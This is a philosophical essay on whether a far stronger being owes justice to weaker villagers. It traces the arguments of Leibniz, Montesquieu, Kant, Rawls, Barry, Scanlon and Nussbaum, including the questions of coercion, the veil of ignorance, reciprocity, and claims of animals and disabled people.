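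## Justice among all rational beings, from Leibniz to Kant

Some philosophers have held that a superior being would owe the villagers justice because both can reason, whether or not it liked them or needed their work. The Stoics had regarded gods and humans as fellow citizens for this reason. Leibniz and the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant took the idea further, though they disagreed about how much justice requires of the stronger party.

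### One notion of justice for God and humans

Leibniz wrote two drafts on justice in French around 1703, probably for Sophie Charlotte, the queen in Prussia. In the first, which Celi Hirata translated into Portuguese as *Meditação sobre a noção comum de justiça* (2024), he took up Plato's question of whether something is just because God wills it, or God wills it because it is just. Leibniz thought the first answer would make it pointless to praise God's justice, since God would have been just whatever he did. It would also make God hard to tell apart from a powerful devil who ruled the world. People might have to honour such a devil out of fear, but it would still be evil.

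Hobbes held that God has the right to rule because his power is irresistible. Leibniz agreed as a young man, and Hirata quotes a 1669 work in which Leibniz credited Hobbes with proving it. By 1703 Leibniz thought Hobbes had confused what someone can do with what he ought to do. If power made people just, the most powerful people would be the most just, and they aren't. Leibniz gave the example of two tyrants in Sicily, a father and son both called Dionysius. The father destroyed many honest men, and the son was less cruel. But if getting away with something made it just, the father would have been more just than the son, because he kept his power while the son lost his and became a schoolteacher in Corinth.

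*Leibniz on Justice as a Common Concept* (Blank 2006) points out another absurd consequence of defining justice as whatever pleases the powerful. If a powerful judge and a powerless judge both declare the same act just, only the powerful judge's verdict makes it just, but nobody uses the word "just" this way.

Leibniz concluded that whatever makes someone just must be the same in God and in humans. He thought God's perfect justice differs only in degree from human justice, which is mixed with mistakes and faults. Blank reconstructs the argument by considering three ways to deny this conclusion. If only God has justice, no human being has ever acted justly. If only humans have it, God is not just. If "justice" names one thing in God and another in humans, the word has lost its meaning.

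This argument works against people who already believe that God is just, as nearly all of Leibniz's readers did. The villagers have no such belief about a superior being that arrived last week. They could suppose that "just" applies only between humans, as "married" does, and the meaning of the word would not prove them wrong.

Leibniz thought it would be as ridiculous to suppose that angels have another justice as that they have another arithmetic. For example, the differences between successive square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on) are the successive odd numbers 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. To enlarge a square of tiles from n to n + 1 on each side, you add n tiles along one edge, n along the adjacent edge, and one in the corner, which makes 2n + 1, and an angel would need the same number.

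But this comparison, like Montesquieu's with the circle, gives a being no reason to leave the grain alone. According to the publisher's summary of the English translation, *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice* (2012), Leibniz's argument never becomes quite as strong as it threatens to be.

### From doing no harm to doing good

The second draft, *Sur la notion commune de la justice*, comes closer to a proof. Leibniz began by defining justice as a constant will to act so that nobody has reason to complain about us, a definition he expected everyone to accept. He then asked what people have reason to complain about.

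People can certainly complain if we harm them, and Leibniz argued that they can also complain if we refuse to help them. He had read of a man in the East Indies who was being chased by an elephant and survived because someone in a nearby house beat a drum. If the neighbour had heard him shouting and refused to beat it, the man would surely have had a right to complain. The same seems true of a drowning man if someone won't throw him a rope, or of someone in pain if the owner of a healing spring won't spare a few glasses. Leibniz then considered someone who won't remove an obstacle to another person's good fortune, and finally someone who won't provide the good fortune himself, though it would be no trouble to him. He thought that in each case we would complain if we were in the other person's place, so the other person can complain of us.

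Leibniz therefore defined justice as "the charity of the wise", meaning kindness guided by wisdom. On this view, a superior being that could easily hold back the flood would owe it to the villagers to do so. Gauthier's proviso only prohibits making others worse off, so it would allow the being to do nothing.

The steps are small, but they may still lead too far. We complain about not getting things we had no right to, such as a friend's dinner invitation. Leibniz allowed that someone might prefer to use the word "just" only for doing no harm, since people can use words as they like. But he asked why such a person refrains from harm, and whether the same reasons would lead him to do good. This is a fair question to ask a neighbour, who has to worry about what others will do to him, but it is less clear how a superior being would answer it.

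### A being with nothing to fear

Leibniz imagined a being with nothing to fear or hope for from us, such as a spirit or an immortal man whom nobody could wound. He expected Hobbes to say that it would have no obligation to spare us. We couldn't appeal to its fear of retaliation, and we couldn't ask it to imagine itself in our place, because it would never be there.

Leibniz partly conceded this. He thought that humans can put themselves in each other's place because they share a condition, but that God's justice must have another source. In his view, God acts from a love of perfection, which means taking pleasure in it, and the best people have the same motive. Most people would commit a great crime for a great fortune if nobody would ever find out, but a few would find the act too ugly to enjoy the money.

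So a being could be just to us without sharing our needs or fearing us. But a strong being might take no pleasure in perfection, and the villagers need to know what it would owe them. Leibniz's psychology makes this harder for him to answer because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he held that nobody can have an obligation except for his own good. If such a being also had nothing to fear, it would seem to have no obligation to leave the barns alone.

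Leibniz answered that every being except God has something to fear, because God ensures that those who act justly end up well and those who act unjustly end up badly. This answer is of little help to a villager who doesn't believe that God does this.

However, Leibniz also accused Hobbes of confusing a right with its effect, and this objection doesn't depend on God. A man who has built a house or forged a sword owns it, even if somebody else drives him out or disarms him in a war. He can't enjoy his right while there is no judge to enforce it, but he still has it.

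Leibniz applied similar reasoning to slavery, though Jorati (2019) says in *Leibniz on Slavery and the Ownership of Human Beings* that scholars have largely neglected his argument. Leibniz argued that a person's body belongs to his soul, and that nobody can acquire a soul. Even if the law allowed slavery, a master could therefore have at most a right to use the slave without damaging him, and would have no right to make him wicked or miserable. Leibniz added that master and slave are fellow citizens under God. A superior being that captured the village would be in the master's position, and its greater power would not make it the villagers' owner.

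### The same relation for God, angel and man

Montesquieu was also interested in the case of a being that needs nothing, which he took up in *The Persian Letters* (1721), a novel of letters to and from Persian travellers in Europe. In the letter usually numbered 83, a traveller writes that justice is a relation of suitability between two things, and that it stays the same whether God, an angel or a man perceives it. Montesquieu later opened *The Spirit of the Laws* with much the same idea.

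According to the letter, people act unjustly because they gain by it. God needs nothing, so if he did wrong he would do it for no reason, which would make him the wickedest of all beings. A mutual advantage theorist would say that a being that needs nothing from us has no reason to be just, but Montesquieu points out that it also has no reason to be unjust.

This reassures us only about a being that has no needs. Martians who want the grain for building material have an ordinary reason to take it. A being can also do great harm without wanting anything from its victims, as people do when they build a road over an anthill.

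The letter then claims that we should love justice even if there were no God. It ends less confidently, saying that if justice did depend on human conventions, that would be a terrible truth we would have to hide from ourselves. This is a reason to hope that justice is eternal, but not evidence that it is.

### Kant on right and coercion

Leibniz and Montesquieu held that one standard applies to all rational beings. Kant tried to work out what that standard requires. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he separated right, the part of morality that others may enforce, from the duties of virtue, which include helping people in need.

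For Kant, right concerns only how one person's choices affect what others are free to choose. If a villager sells a newcomer a boat, right does not depend on whether the newcomer will profit from it or whether the villager needed the money. Kant's principle is that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. Freedom here means not being subject to another person's choice. Someone who takes your boat without asking decides for you how it is used, and he could not allow everyone to do the same without losing control over his own things.

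Kant thought every human being has a single innate right, to as much freedom as is compatible with everyone else's. This right includes an innate equality, which means others can't bind you to more than you can bind them to in return. He based the right on our humanity, which he seems to have understood as the ability to choose our own ends, not as a matter of biology. For Kant, people therefore have equal standing however much they differ in strength or intelligence.

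Kant requires much less of a superior being as a matter of right than Leibniz does. A being that watches the flood carry off the barns may fail in a duty of virtue, but it doesn't interfere with anyone's freedom unless it empties the barns itself.

Kant also held that having a right and being authorised to use coercion are the same thing. If a man stands in a doorway and won't let you leave the room, he is hindering your freedom. Pushing him aside only hinders that hindrance, so it is consistent with freedom under a universal law. Likewise, a creditor who claims his money is saying that the debtor may be made to pay, not just that conscience requires it. Strict right, which is right without any appeal to conscience, is then a system in which everyone may coerce everyone else on the same terms. Kant compared it to the equality of action and reaction between physical bodies.

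### Four kinds of being

Kant then asked which beings humans could have relations of right with. He sorted them by whether they have rights and whether they have duties.

| Has rights? | Has duties? | Kant's example | Relation of right with humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Beings without reason | No |
| Yes | Yes | Human beings | Yes |
| No | Yes | Slaves or serfs without personality | No, because there are no such beings |
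| Yes | No | God | Not one that philosophy can establish |

The row for slaves shows how Kant understood duties. A being that has duties can recognise a law and act on it, and for Kant this made it a person, with rights of its own. So nobody can have duties without rights. If Kant is right, a superior being would contradict itself by telling the villagers that they must keep their promises to it but have no claims on it in return. Kant didn't apply this consistently, since he thought that a criminal could lose his dignity and become a mere tool of somebody else.

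Kant held that we have no relation of right with God because we never meet him in experience. Later in the same work, he argued that a duty to someone is a constraint that this person's will puts on us, so we can have such duties only to persons we encounter. He concluded that, as far as we can tell by reason, we have no duties to God or angels.

A being that camps across the river and talks to the villagers is a person they encounter, so it belongs in the same row as human beings, even if it is an angel and superior to them. Kant put only humans there because they were the only rational beings he had met.

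### The great Aeon

Two years earlier, in a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant discussed a superior being's claim to be obeyed. He first explained that the citizens of a state are free if they have to obey only laws they could have agreed to. They are equal if no one can put another under a legal obligation without accepting a law that would let the other do the same to him. He then asked whether these principles would also hold between humans and higher beings.

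Kant suggested a great Aeon as the highest being he could imagine below God. Some ancient religious writers used that name for powers that come forth from God. Suppose a person and the Aeon each do their duty in their own position. Kant saw no reason why the person should have only the duty to obey while the Aeon has the right to command. Both are under law because both have duties, even though the Aeon is a higher being.

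An Aeon could still give orders. A ship's captain commands the crew, but the law that gives him his authority also limits it, and a sailor whom he cheats of his wages can complain under that law. An Aeon could hold a similar post under laws that everyone concerned could agree to, but being an Aeon wouldn't entitle it to the post.

Kant made an exception for God, whom he described as "the only one where the concept of duty ends". His *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) helps to explain why. We say that someone ought to do something when he could fail to do it, for example because he is tempted. A perfectly good will always does what reason requires, so it makes no sense to say that it ought to. God therefore has no duties because he can't go wrong, whereas Hobbes would say it is because nobody can resist him, so on Kant's view a being would come no closer to the exception by becoming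 stronger.

Kant exempted God from the principle of equality but not from the principle of freedom. He held that even divine laws oblige people only if their own reason could have agreed to them, because they first come to know God's will through their own reason.

Perhaps an Aeon could also have a perfectly good will. The reasoning of the *Groundwork* implies that it would then have no duties either, although Kant's footnote assumes that it does. This would do the villagers little harm, since such a being would never rob them. However, a being might falsely claim to be perfect in order to be obeyed. The villagers have good reason to doubt that claim if the being comes to take their grain, because this suggests that it has needs, and Kant thought that beings with needs can always be tempted.

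### A common law without a common nature

The argument from common natural laws depends on two premises, that justice needs a law common to both parties and that beings of different natures share no law. Kant accepted the first and rejected the second. An Aeon may have no body, hunger or fear of death, but if it has duties, it can act on a law, and Kant thought that reason gives the same law to every being that can do so. Justice can therefore hold between parties who are unequal by nature. They are equal in standing because, under the law that binds them both, neither may bind the other on one-sided terms.

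Defenders of the rational reading still had to show that principles of conduct bind anyone who can understand them. A being that makes claims partly shows this by making them. Suppose it accuses a guide of cheating because he abandoned it in a marsh. It is appealing to a rule about agreements, and the only reason it could give for the rule to protect it and not the guide is that it is itself. A rule with no other basis would only be that being's wish.

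Kant's case against a superior being that demands obedience is stronger than his case against one that just takes what it wants and never accuses anyone. He thought the second being would still be acting on reasons, and that acting on reasons commits any agent to principles that everyone could act on. Many philosophers doubt that merely acting on reasons commits an agent to such principles.

### An agent nobody can coerce

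Kant's account of coercion seems to undermine this. If a right is an authorisation to coerce, and strict right is coercion on equal terms, an agent that nobody can coerce appears to be outside right. Kant would then exclude such an agent from justice, as Hume excluded creatures too weak to resist.

Part of the answer is that a right to use force differs from the power to use it. The villagers, like Leibniz's man who has lost his house in a war, may be entitled to drive the being from their barns even though they could never do it.

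But Kant also wanted rights to be secured in practice. He wrote that a neighbour who lives under no common law with me harms me even if he has done nothing yet, because he is a constant threat. I may therefore require him either to join me under a common law or to go away. Kant held that all people who can influence one another ought to live under some civil constitution.

Kant assigned coercion to public institutions because he thought that even well-meaning people would disagree about their rights, and that without a court each would be the judge in his own case. The stronger person would then win every dispute, however honest he was. In a working state, a frail widow can sue a prizefighter who owes her rent, and if he refuses to pay, the bailiffs take his furniture. Coercion on equal terms therefore doesn't require the parties to be equally strong, as long as the state is stronger than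 either of them.

This improves on Hume and Gauthier, who looked at what the two parties could do to each other. It explains how very unequal people can have equal and effective rights. Newcomers who settled near a large enough town would have to obey its courts like anybody else.

### When the court is weaker than the defendant

Now suppose the village has a court, and the superior being is stronger than the village. The court finds that the being took a widow's grain and orders it to pay her back. The being ignores the order, and the bailiffs can't enforce it.

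Kant's theory still condemns what the being did, but the widow's position is worse than it would be in a working state. He held that people have an innate right to freedom even without institutions, so the being would wrong her if it killed or enslaved her. But he thought that claims to things are only provisional without a public authority that has power over everyone. She may defend the grain, and the being should join in setting up an authority that could settle the matter, but until it does, her claim isn't fully secure.

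Kant saw no power above states, yet he insisted that no independent state, large or small, may be acquired by another through inheritance, purchase or gift, because that would treat a society of human beings as a thing. He held that even in wartime states may not use assassins or poisoners or break the terms of a surrender, because this would destroy the trust that any later peace depends on. He thought that some of these prohibitions hold strictly in all circumstances, and none of them depends on who could enforce it.

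But he also held that in a war neither state can declare the other an unjust enemy, since only a judge could decide that. Together these claims suggest that the being may not own or exterminate the villagers, and that no court is needed to establish this. They also suggest that if the being sincerely disputes the boundary of a meadow, nobody can say with authority who is right.

The being could also offer to solve the problem by becoming the public authority itself. It is strong enough to enforce the law against everyone else, and it might judge the villagers' disputes better than their own court does, but nobody could enforce the law against the being.

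Kant had faced this difficulty with human rulers. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he wrote that every subject can use the law to coerce every other, except for the head of state. If someone could coerce the head of state, that person would be the real head of state, and the chain of superiors would never end. So Kant prohibited rebellion even against a tyrant. Yet in the same essay he rejected Hobbes's view that a ruler can do his subjects no injustice, arguing that the people have rights against the ruler that they can never give up, though they may not enforce these rights by coercion.

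This helps the villagers, because it shows that Kant recognised rights that nobody may enforce. It also means he can't consistently say that a right is always the same thing as an authorisation to coerce. The claim about coercion seems the better one to give up, because it describes how rights work in a state with good courts, and the widow in the village needs an account of what she is owed without such courts.

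The prohibition on rebellion is more troubling. If the being makes itself the ruler, the villagers may lose even their earlier right to resist. A Kantian could reply that a legitimate ruler must represent the united will of the people and make only laws they could have given themselves, and that a conqueror does neither. But Kant also told subjects not to question the origin of the power they live under, and said that after a successful revolution they must obey the new government. On those terms, a strong enough being could gain by conquest much of the authority that Kant denied it in the footnote about the Aeon. The footnote is easier to defend than the prohibition, which seems to come more from Kant's fear of anarchy than from his principle of right.

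In the meantime the villagers have obligations to the being too. It is a person with rights, so they may not cheat it or attack it without cause. Each side can demand that the other accept a common law. But the villagers don't have to obey the being just because it is stronger or cleverer.

### Animals and Korsgaard's revision

Kant's division excludes the lion, because he held that beings without reason can't bind us and that we therefore have no duties to them. He did oppose cruelty to animals in *The Metaphysics of Morals*. He thought that any killing should be quick and painless, that people should not overwork animals, and that they should be grateful to an old horse or dog for its long service. He also condemned painful experiments done merely out of curiosity. But he considered these duties to ourselves, because cruelty weakens the sympathy we need in our dealings with other people.

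In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant told a story about Leibniz, who examined an insect under a microscope and then put it carefully back on its leaf. Kant thought Leibniz had come to care about the insect because studying it had taught him something. On Kant's theory, Leibniz would not have wronged the insect by crushing it.

This explanation of why cruelty is wrong seems backwards. Suppose a man found that tormenting a trapped lion for an hour made him kinder to his family for a week. On Kant's account, the main objection to tormenting it would disappear, but the lion would suffer just as much. And if the lion's pain didn't matter, it is hard to see why ignoring it would be bad for anyone's character.

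The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tried to correct Kant from within his own theory, most fully in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She agreed that only rational beings can make moral laws and obey them, but denied that these laws protect only rational beings. When I pursue something because it is good for me, such as a meal or relief from pain, I treat it as worth pursuing, and I expect others to take it into account. I can do this only if I think what is good for me matters because I matter. But hunger and pain are bad for me because I am an animal, and I would mind them even if I couldn't reason about them. Things can also be good or bad for other animals, so it would be inconsistent to claim that my good matters on this basis and deny that theirs does.

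Korsgaard therefore distinguished two meanings of Kant's phrase "end in itself": a being who shares in making laws for everyone, and a being whose good is worth pursuing for its own sake. Lions are ends in themselves only in the second sense. We can wrong them even though they can't wrong us, just as the guardian could wrong the infant whose house he sold.

A more orthodox Kantian could object that in my own case I value my ability to choose my ends, so a meal matters because a rational being has chosen it. This may be true of a plan to learn the violin, but it is less plausible for pain. A man with a crushed hand doesn't think his agony matters because it interferes with his plans.

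The claim that an animal's good matters does not by itself establish that the animal has rights. In an earlier paper, *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, Korsgaard argued for those rights partly from Kant's idea that all people originally possess the earth in common, since everyone has to live somewhere. Animals also have to live somewhere, so the argument gives them some claim to a place on the earth and to what they need to live there, though it can't impose duties on them in return.

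A superior being might decide that human reasoning is too weak to count as reasoning, much as people have decided about lions. Kant would answer that anyone who can recognise a law and act on it has rights, however slowly he reasons. If the being rejected this, Korsgaard's revision would also give the villagers a second argument, that hunger is bad for them and that the being expects others to respect what is good for itself.

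Korsgaard's argument does not settle how much the villagers' hunger should count against the being's own interests. It also does not apply to a being for which nothing is good or bad, because it starts from the fact that things can be good or bad for us, as they can for the lion. Such a being might follow its purposes without caring whether they succeeded, and would then never have claimed that its own good matters. Kant's argument could still apply to it if it acted for reasons.

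## Contract theories that do not rest on bargaining power

Gauthier let the parties bargain in full knowledge of their strength. Other philosophers have kept the idea of an agreement but tried to stop strength from affecting its terms. John Rawls imagined parties who don't know how strong they are. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon let the parties know their strength, but asked which principles they could reasonably reject.

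### Rawls's two ideas

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, described a society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. People live better by working together than alone, but each prefers a larger share of what they produce together, so they need principles for dividing it. He took the circumstances of justice largely from Hume and thought his own list added nothing essential to Hume's. On that list, resources must be moderately scarce, people's powers must be similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, and others acting together must be able to block anyone's plans. People also have different aims and limited knowledge, and they make conflicting claims that each thinks should be met.

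Rawls thought that without these conditions there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage if nothing threatened life or limb. On a strict reading, this means that justice does not apply between the newcomers and the village by the river, because the newcomers can dominate the village.

Rawls's other idea seems to lead to the opposite conclusion. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know general facts about psychology and economics but nothing about their own characteristics or circumstances. In *A Theory of Justice*, they don't even know how intelligent or strong they are, so none of them can hold out for terms that reward strength. If the villagers and the newcomers had to choose a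 rule about stored grain without knowing which side of the river they would be on, they would be unlikely to choose one that let the better-armed side take the grain.

Rawls also denied that dividing things by threat advantage is a conception of justice. He discussed an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke the piano, and each disturbs the other. Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither did, while Luke has the opposite preference. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls then supposed that Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays. By the same reasoning, Matthew may now play whenever he likes. Rawls took this result as a sign that something had gone wrong. The example also applies to a superior being, which would gain a larger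 share simply by caring less about what the villagers did.

### Those who can give justice

Rawls held that his principles protect any being with two moral powers. One is the capacity for a conception of one's own good, such as a plan of life. The other is the capacity for a sense of justice, which he defined as a normally effective desire to apply and act on principles of justice. He summed this up as "those who can give justice are owed justice".

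Neither power requires a human body or the ability to hurt anyone. A superior being that had both would have the same basic rights as a villager, because Rawls treated moral personality as a range property, which everyone above a threshold holds equally. Rawls also counted undeveloped capacities, so his account includes infants. He admitted that people who permanently lack the moral powers might present a difficulty, but didn't try to resolve it. He was unsure whether claims of justice require these powers, though he thought it would be unwise in practice to withhold justice from any human for lacking them.

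His definition of the sense of justice includes a desire to act on principles of justice, which causes trouble in a case he didn't discuss. A being might understand those principles perfectly but have no desire to act on them and be unable ever to acquire one. It would then lack a sense of justice, and the villagers might not owe it strict justice. But it would be strange if the being, like a lion, also owed them nothing. We excuse the lion because it can't understand what it is doing, which isn't true of this being.

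### Barry's criticism

In *Theories of Justice*, Brian Barry argued that Rawls had combined two theories that don't belong together, one in which justice comes from mutual advantage in restraining self-interest and one in which it comes from impartiality. Rough equality of power fits a theory of mutual advantage because it explains why even strong people gain by accepting rules, though it doesn't explain why the rules bind someone who would gain by ignoring them. The veil of ignorance is meant to make people impartial by removing strength from consideration. But if strength has no bearing on what justice requires, it is hard to see why justice should begin only when people are about equally strong.

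Brandstedt (2015), in *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice*, quotes Barry's example of Red Cloud, a Sioux chief who asked for what was right and just. Barry observed that a follower of Hume would have to tell Red Cloud that these words did not apply between Indians and whites, because rifles were superior to bows. The same reasoning would imply that Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa were outside the scope of justice rather than unjust. Barry accepted that justice would be unnecessary in conditions of great abundance, but he thought fairness still mattered in extreme scarcity, for example when doctors have to decide which of the injured to treat first.

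Future generations are an even harder case for theories that make justice depend on power. People now living can ruin the lives of later generations, who can do nothing in return, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes this asymmetry as permanent. Rawls first dealt with it by assuming that the parties in the original position care about their descendants. Barry objected that justice would then extend only as far as the parties' concern. The dog Rosko was in a similar position, because his only protection was Bob's affection. Rawls later required the parties to choose a principle of saving that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This gives people claims against predecessors whom they will never be able to help or harm. If future people can have such claims, then presumably villagers who are only badly armed can have them too.

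### When the question arises

The best reply to Barry is that the circumstances of justice determine when people need principles of justice, not who has claims under them. Brandstedt defends a version of this reply in which the circumstances are a practical problem and justice is the solution. He quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's remark that the circumstances of justice are in the first place circumstances of injustice.

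Rawls's summary supports this reading. He wrote that the circumstances of justice obtain whenever people who take no interest in each other's interests make conflicting claims under moderate scarcity. He doesn't mention equal strength there, and the summary fits the village, where both sides want grain and there isn't enough for everyone to have what they want. Superior weapons determine who wins that conflict, but they don't remove the scarcity that causes it.

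Brandstedt himself keeps rough equality on the list because he thinks ethical principles can't guide people where one or a few can dominate the others. He argues that future generations meet this condition indirectly, because the people who ignore them can't simply dominate the people who care about them. He may well be right about when principles are likely to have much effect. But someone who can dominate others can also decide not to. The Athenians could have sailed away from Melos, and their leaving would have been easier to credit to justice than if the Melians had had a larger fleet.

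The reply still leaves a gap in Rawls's theory. The parties in the original position know that the circumstances of justice hold, including rough equality of power, so they choose principles for a society that nobody can dominate. If they knew that one member might be far stronger than all the others combined, they might want extra safeguards. So the villagers could have claims of justice against the being, but Rawls may not have worked out what those claims are.

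### Whether a veil is enough

Hiding from people how strong they are doesn't automatically protect the weak. *Someone Else's Shoes*, in the London Review of Books, describes an argument by John Harsanyi that people behind the veil who calculated only their own advantage would choose whatever gave the highest average satisfaction. Suppose nine villagers and one superior being live in the valley. If the being leaves the grain alone, each of the ten gets 10 units of satisfaction. If it takes the grain, the villagers get 0 and the being gets 200, which raises the average from 10 to 20. Someone who cared only about the average would choose to let it take the grain, despite a nine in ten chance of being a hungry villager.

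Rawls's principles would forbid this, because they allow unequal rewards only if these make the worst-off as well off as they can be. But Barry concluded that nobody could get such principles from calculation alone, and that Rawls must have assumed some idea of justice at the start. *Justice as Something Else*, which criticizes the whole approach, similarly calls it dubious to use morals to generate morals. It also asks why we should ignore a fact just because it is morally arbitrary. A superior being could likewise ask why it should ignore its strength just because it didn't earn it.

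### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

Barry responded by using Scanlon's theory to state the moral assumption openly. According to Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced general agreement". Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, explains that the parties in Barry's version know their own abilities, positions and aims. Barry thought they couldn't really agree to anything if they didn't know who they were. They try to further their own aims, but they also want principles that others with the same wish could accept.

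We test a principle by comparing the burden it would put on each person with the burdens that others would bear without it. Letting the newcomers take the grain would leave a villager without food for the winter, while forbidding it would deny a newcomer extra food for a journey for which he already has enough. The villager's objection is much stronger, so he can reasonably reject the principle that permits the theft.

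Scanlon compared individual objections rather than adding them up. Cross connects this with the separateness of persons, the idea that we can't justify a policy to those who do badly under it by pointing out that others do very well. If 95 people in a hundred gained a little by enslaving the other five, the five could still reject the arrangement.

Several critics think Barry's test depends too heavily on the word "reasonably". Richard Arneson objected that the test amounts to telling people to follow the moral rules that have the best moral reasons behind them. This objection is fair if the test is supposed to prove that the villagers matter, but less damaging if we already accept that they do and want to know what follows. Barry began from the moral equality of human beings, and he described the imaginary agreement as a clearer way of handling a question that could in principle be handled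 without it.

### To whom we owe a justification

Scanlon's test depends on whose objections count. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he considered several groups of beings, each smaller than the last. The largest contains everything for which things can go well or badly. The next is limited to conscious beings, then to those that can judge things to be better or worse, then to those capable of moral reasoning. The smallest contains only those with whom we would benefit from mutual restraint. Scanlon thought this last group too small, because he held that we have reason to justify our conduct to anyone who can assess a justification, whether or not we gain by it.

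The villagers and a superior being that can reason about right and wrong therefore owe each other justification, even if they differ in constitution. But Scanlon's groups exclude a being for which nothing is good or bad. Such a being couldn't complain that a principle would burden it, even if it could understand the villagers' complaints. Korsgaard's argument has a similar gap, but on the other side. Here, the villagers could say how the being's conduct would burden them, but it is unclear what they would have to justify to it.

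Infants can't assess a justification. Scanlon thought that infancy is a stage in the life of a being who will be able to, and that being born to human parents gives us strong reason to treat severely disabled people as having the same status. Alternatively, a trustee could speak for those who can't speak for themselves, by asking what they could reasonably object to if they were able. When the guardian sells the house of the infant in his care, a trustee would object on her behalf and could easily say why.

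In an earlier essay, *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), Scanlon suggested that this makes sense only if the being has a point of view, so that there is something it is like to be that being, and if its good is similar enough to ours for us to compare its burdens with our own. A trapped lion seems to qualify, because it feels pain and we know roughly how bad pain is, but a river doesn't. In his later book, Scanlon left open whether to extend his theory to animals in this way or treat cruelty to them as wrong for a different reason.

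Humans might also need a trustee in dealings with a superior being. The villagers can object to losing their grain, but they might not understand a complicated proposal for running the whole valley for the next three hundred years. The being could offer to work out their objections for them, and it might do so more accurately than they could. But the guardian who sold the infant's house was also her trustee, which suggests that the villagers should look for someone else.

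### What a far stronger agent could reasonably reject

Under Scanlon's theory, a superior being cannot reject a principle that protects the villagers merely because it would do better with no agreement. The theory compares each side's complaints. In the earlier bargaining example, the newcomers could complain that a rule against seizure leaves them with the 94 units of the fair bargain instead of the 97 from a costless seizure, while the villagers could complain that a rule permitting seizure takes all 6 of their units.

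The newcomers could reply that the fair comparison is with what each side would have without any rule. But without a rule they could take the grain, so this comparison relies on their threat again. Their objection would be that the rule stops them from doing what it forbids, and a burglar could object to locks on the same ground. Their ability to take the grain makes it easy for them to ignore the villagers' objection, but it doesn't give them a stronger one.

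Strength may still make a difference to what a being can reasonably reject. Scanlon thought that we must prevent something very bad from happening if we can do so with a slight or moderate sacrifice. A being that could stop a flood by lifting a hand would have to do so. But it might be able to help a million villages, and answering every call could leave it no time for anything else. It could reasonably object to a principle that required it to spend its whole life rescuing others. It could not use this objection to defend emptying the villagers' barns, because leaving them alone takes no time.

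A superior being might also claim to know better than the villagers how they should live, and so reject any principle that required their consent. Barry held that nobody can be certain enough about what makes a life good to impose their view on others. The superior being might be more certain than any of us, and with good reason. But the villagers would still have grounds to object to being moved to a better valley against their will, because losing control of their lives is itself a burden. They might reasonably accept some interference to prevent a disaster they couldn't foresee, but it is harder to believe that they would have to accept being managed every day.

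Suppose instead that leaving the grain would be as bad for the being as starvation would be for the villagers. The being would then have a real objection, and the villagers would have to take it into account. Comparing burdens doesn't settle whether the being's interests could count for more simply because it is a higher being.

The test also applies to the villagers. The being could reasonably reject a principle that let people cheat anyone stronger than themselves, because it could then never rely on what they told it. It would have a much weaker objection to letting a starving child take a loaf from a store of food that the being will never finish. The being's strength and wealth affect what it loses in each case, but it still has a claim to honest dealing.

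### Reciprocity and the features of the subject

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan described the choice these theories face in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). If justice is reciprocity, only those who can contribute to cooperation have a claim to share in what it produces. If it is subject-centred, claims depend on other features of a being, such as its needs, rather than what it can offer or threaten. Buchanan pointed out that some people accept rules of reciprocity because they expect to gain, as Gauthier's bargainers do, while others sincerely want to be fair to everyone who contributes. Either form of reciprocity would exclude a person who has nothing to contribute.

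Buchanan objected that people's ability to contribute depends on the kind of cooperation that others have chosen. A man who can't read may be a valuable worker on a farm and of no use in an office. If nearly all the work moves into offices, he stops being a contributor even though he hasn't changed. Whether it was fair to organise work this way seems to be a question of justice, but he would have no claim under a theory that gives claims only to contributors.

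The strongest argument against reciprocity where one side is much more capable seems to be that the more capable side can end its duties of justice on its own. If the newcomers redesigned their boats so that they no longer needed the villagers' nets, the villagers would lose their claims because of a decision in which they had no part.

Rawls's position falls between the two views. The moral powers in his theory are features of a person and do not depend on how much that person produces. But he also wrote that giving justice to those who can give it in return fulfils the principle of reciprocity "at the highest level". His theory therefore covers a bedridden woman with a sense of justice, but it may not cover someone with a very severe mental disability.

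### Nussbaum on disability and animals

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, Rawls simplified his theory by setting disability aside, and returned to what he called "problems of extension" only at the end of his career. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that the problem begins with the idea of a contract. She accused contract theorists of confusing the people who make the rules with the people the rules are for, as Cripps reports in *Saving the Polar Bear, Saving the World* (2010). Someone with a severe mental disability may be unable to help draw up principles, but this is no reason to leave her out of them.

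Nussbaum preferred to ask what a being needs to flourish. Her list of ten central capabilities for humans includes life, bodily health, emotions, play, practical reason and control over one's environment. She held that justice requires giving each person a real opportunity for all ten, at least up to some threshold. On this view, a disabled woman has a claim to care because of the life she could lead with it, whether or not anyone gains by providing it.

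Animals can also flourish or fail to, so Nussbaum extended the theory to all sentient animals, with a separate list for them. The theory would forbid killing animals for sport or luxury goods and would end cruel farming, though she didn't insist that people stop eating meat. She also thought it might be right to protect gazelles from tigers, if people could do so without causing more harm than they prevented. She mentioned that keepers at the Bronx Zoo had given a tiger a ball on a rope so that it could use its hunting abilities without killing anything.

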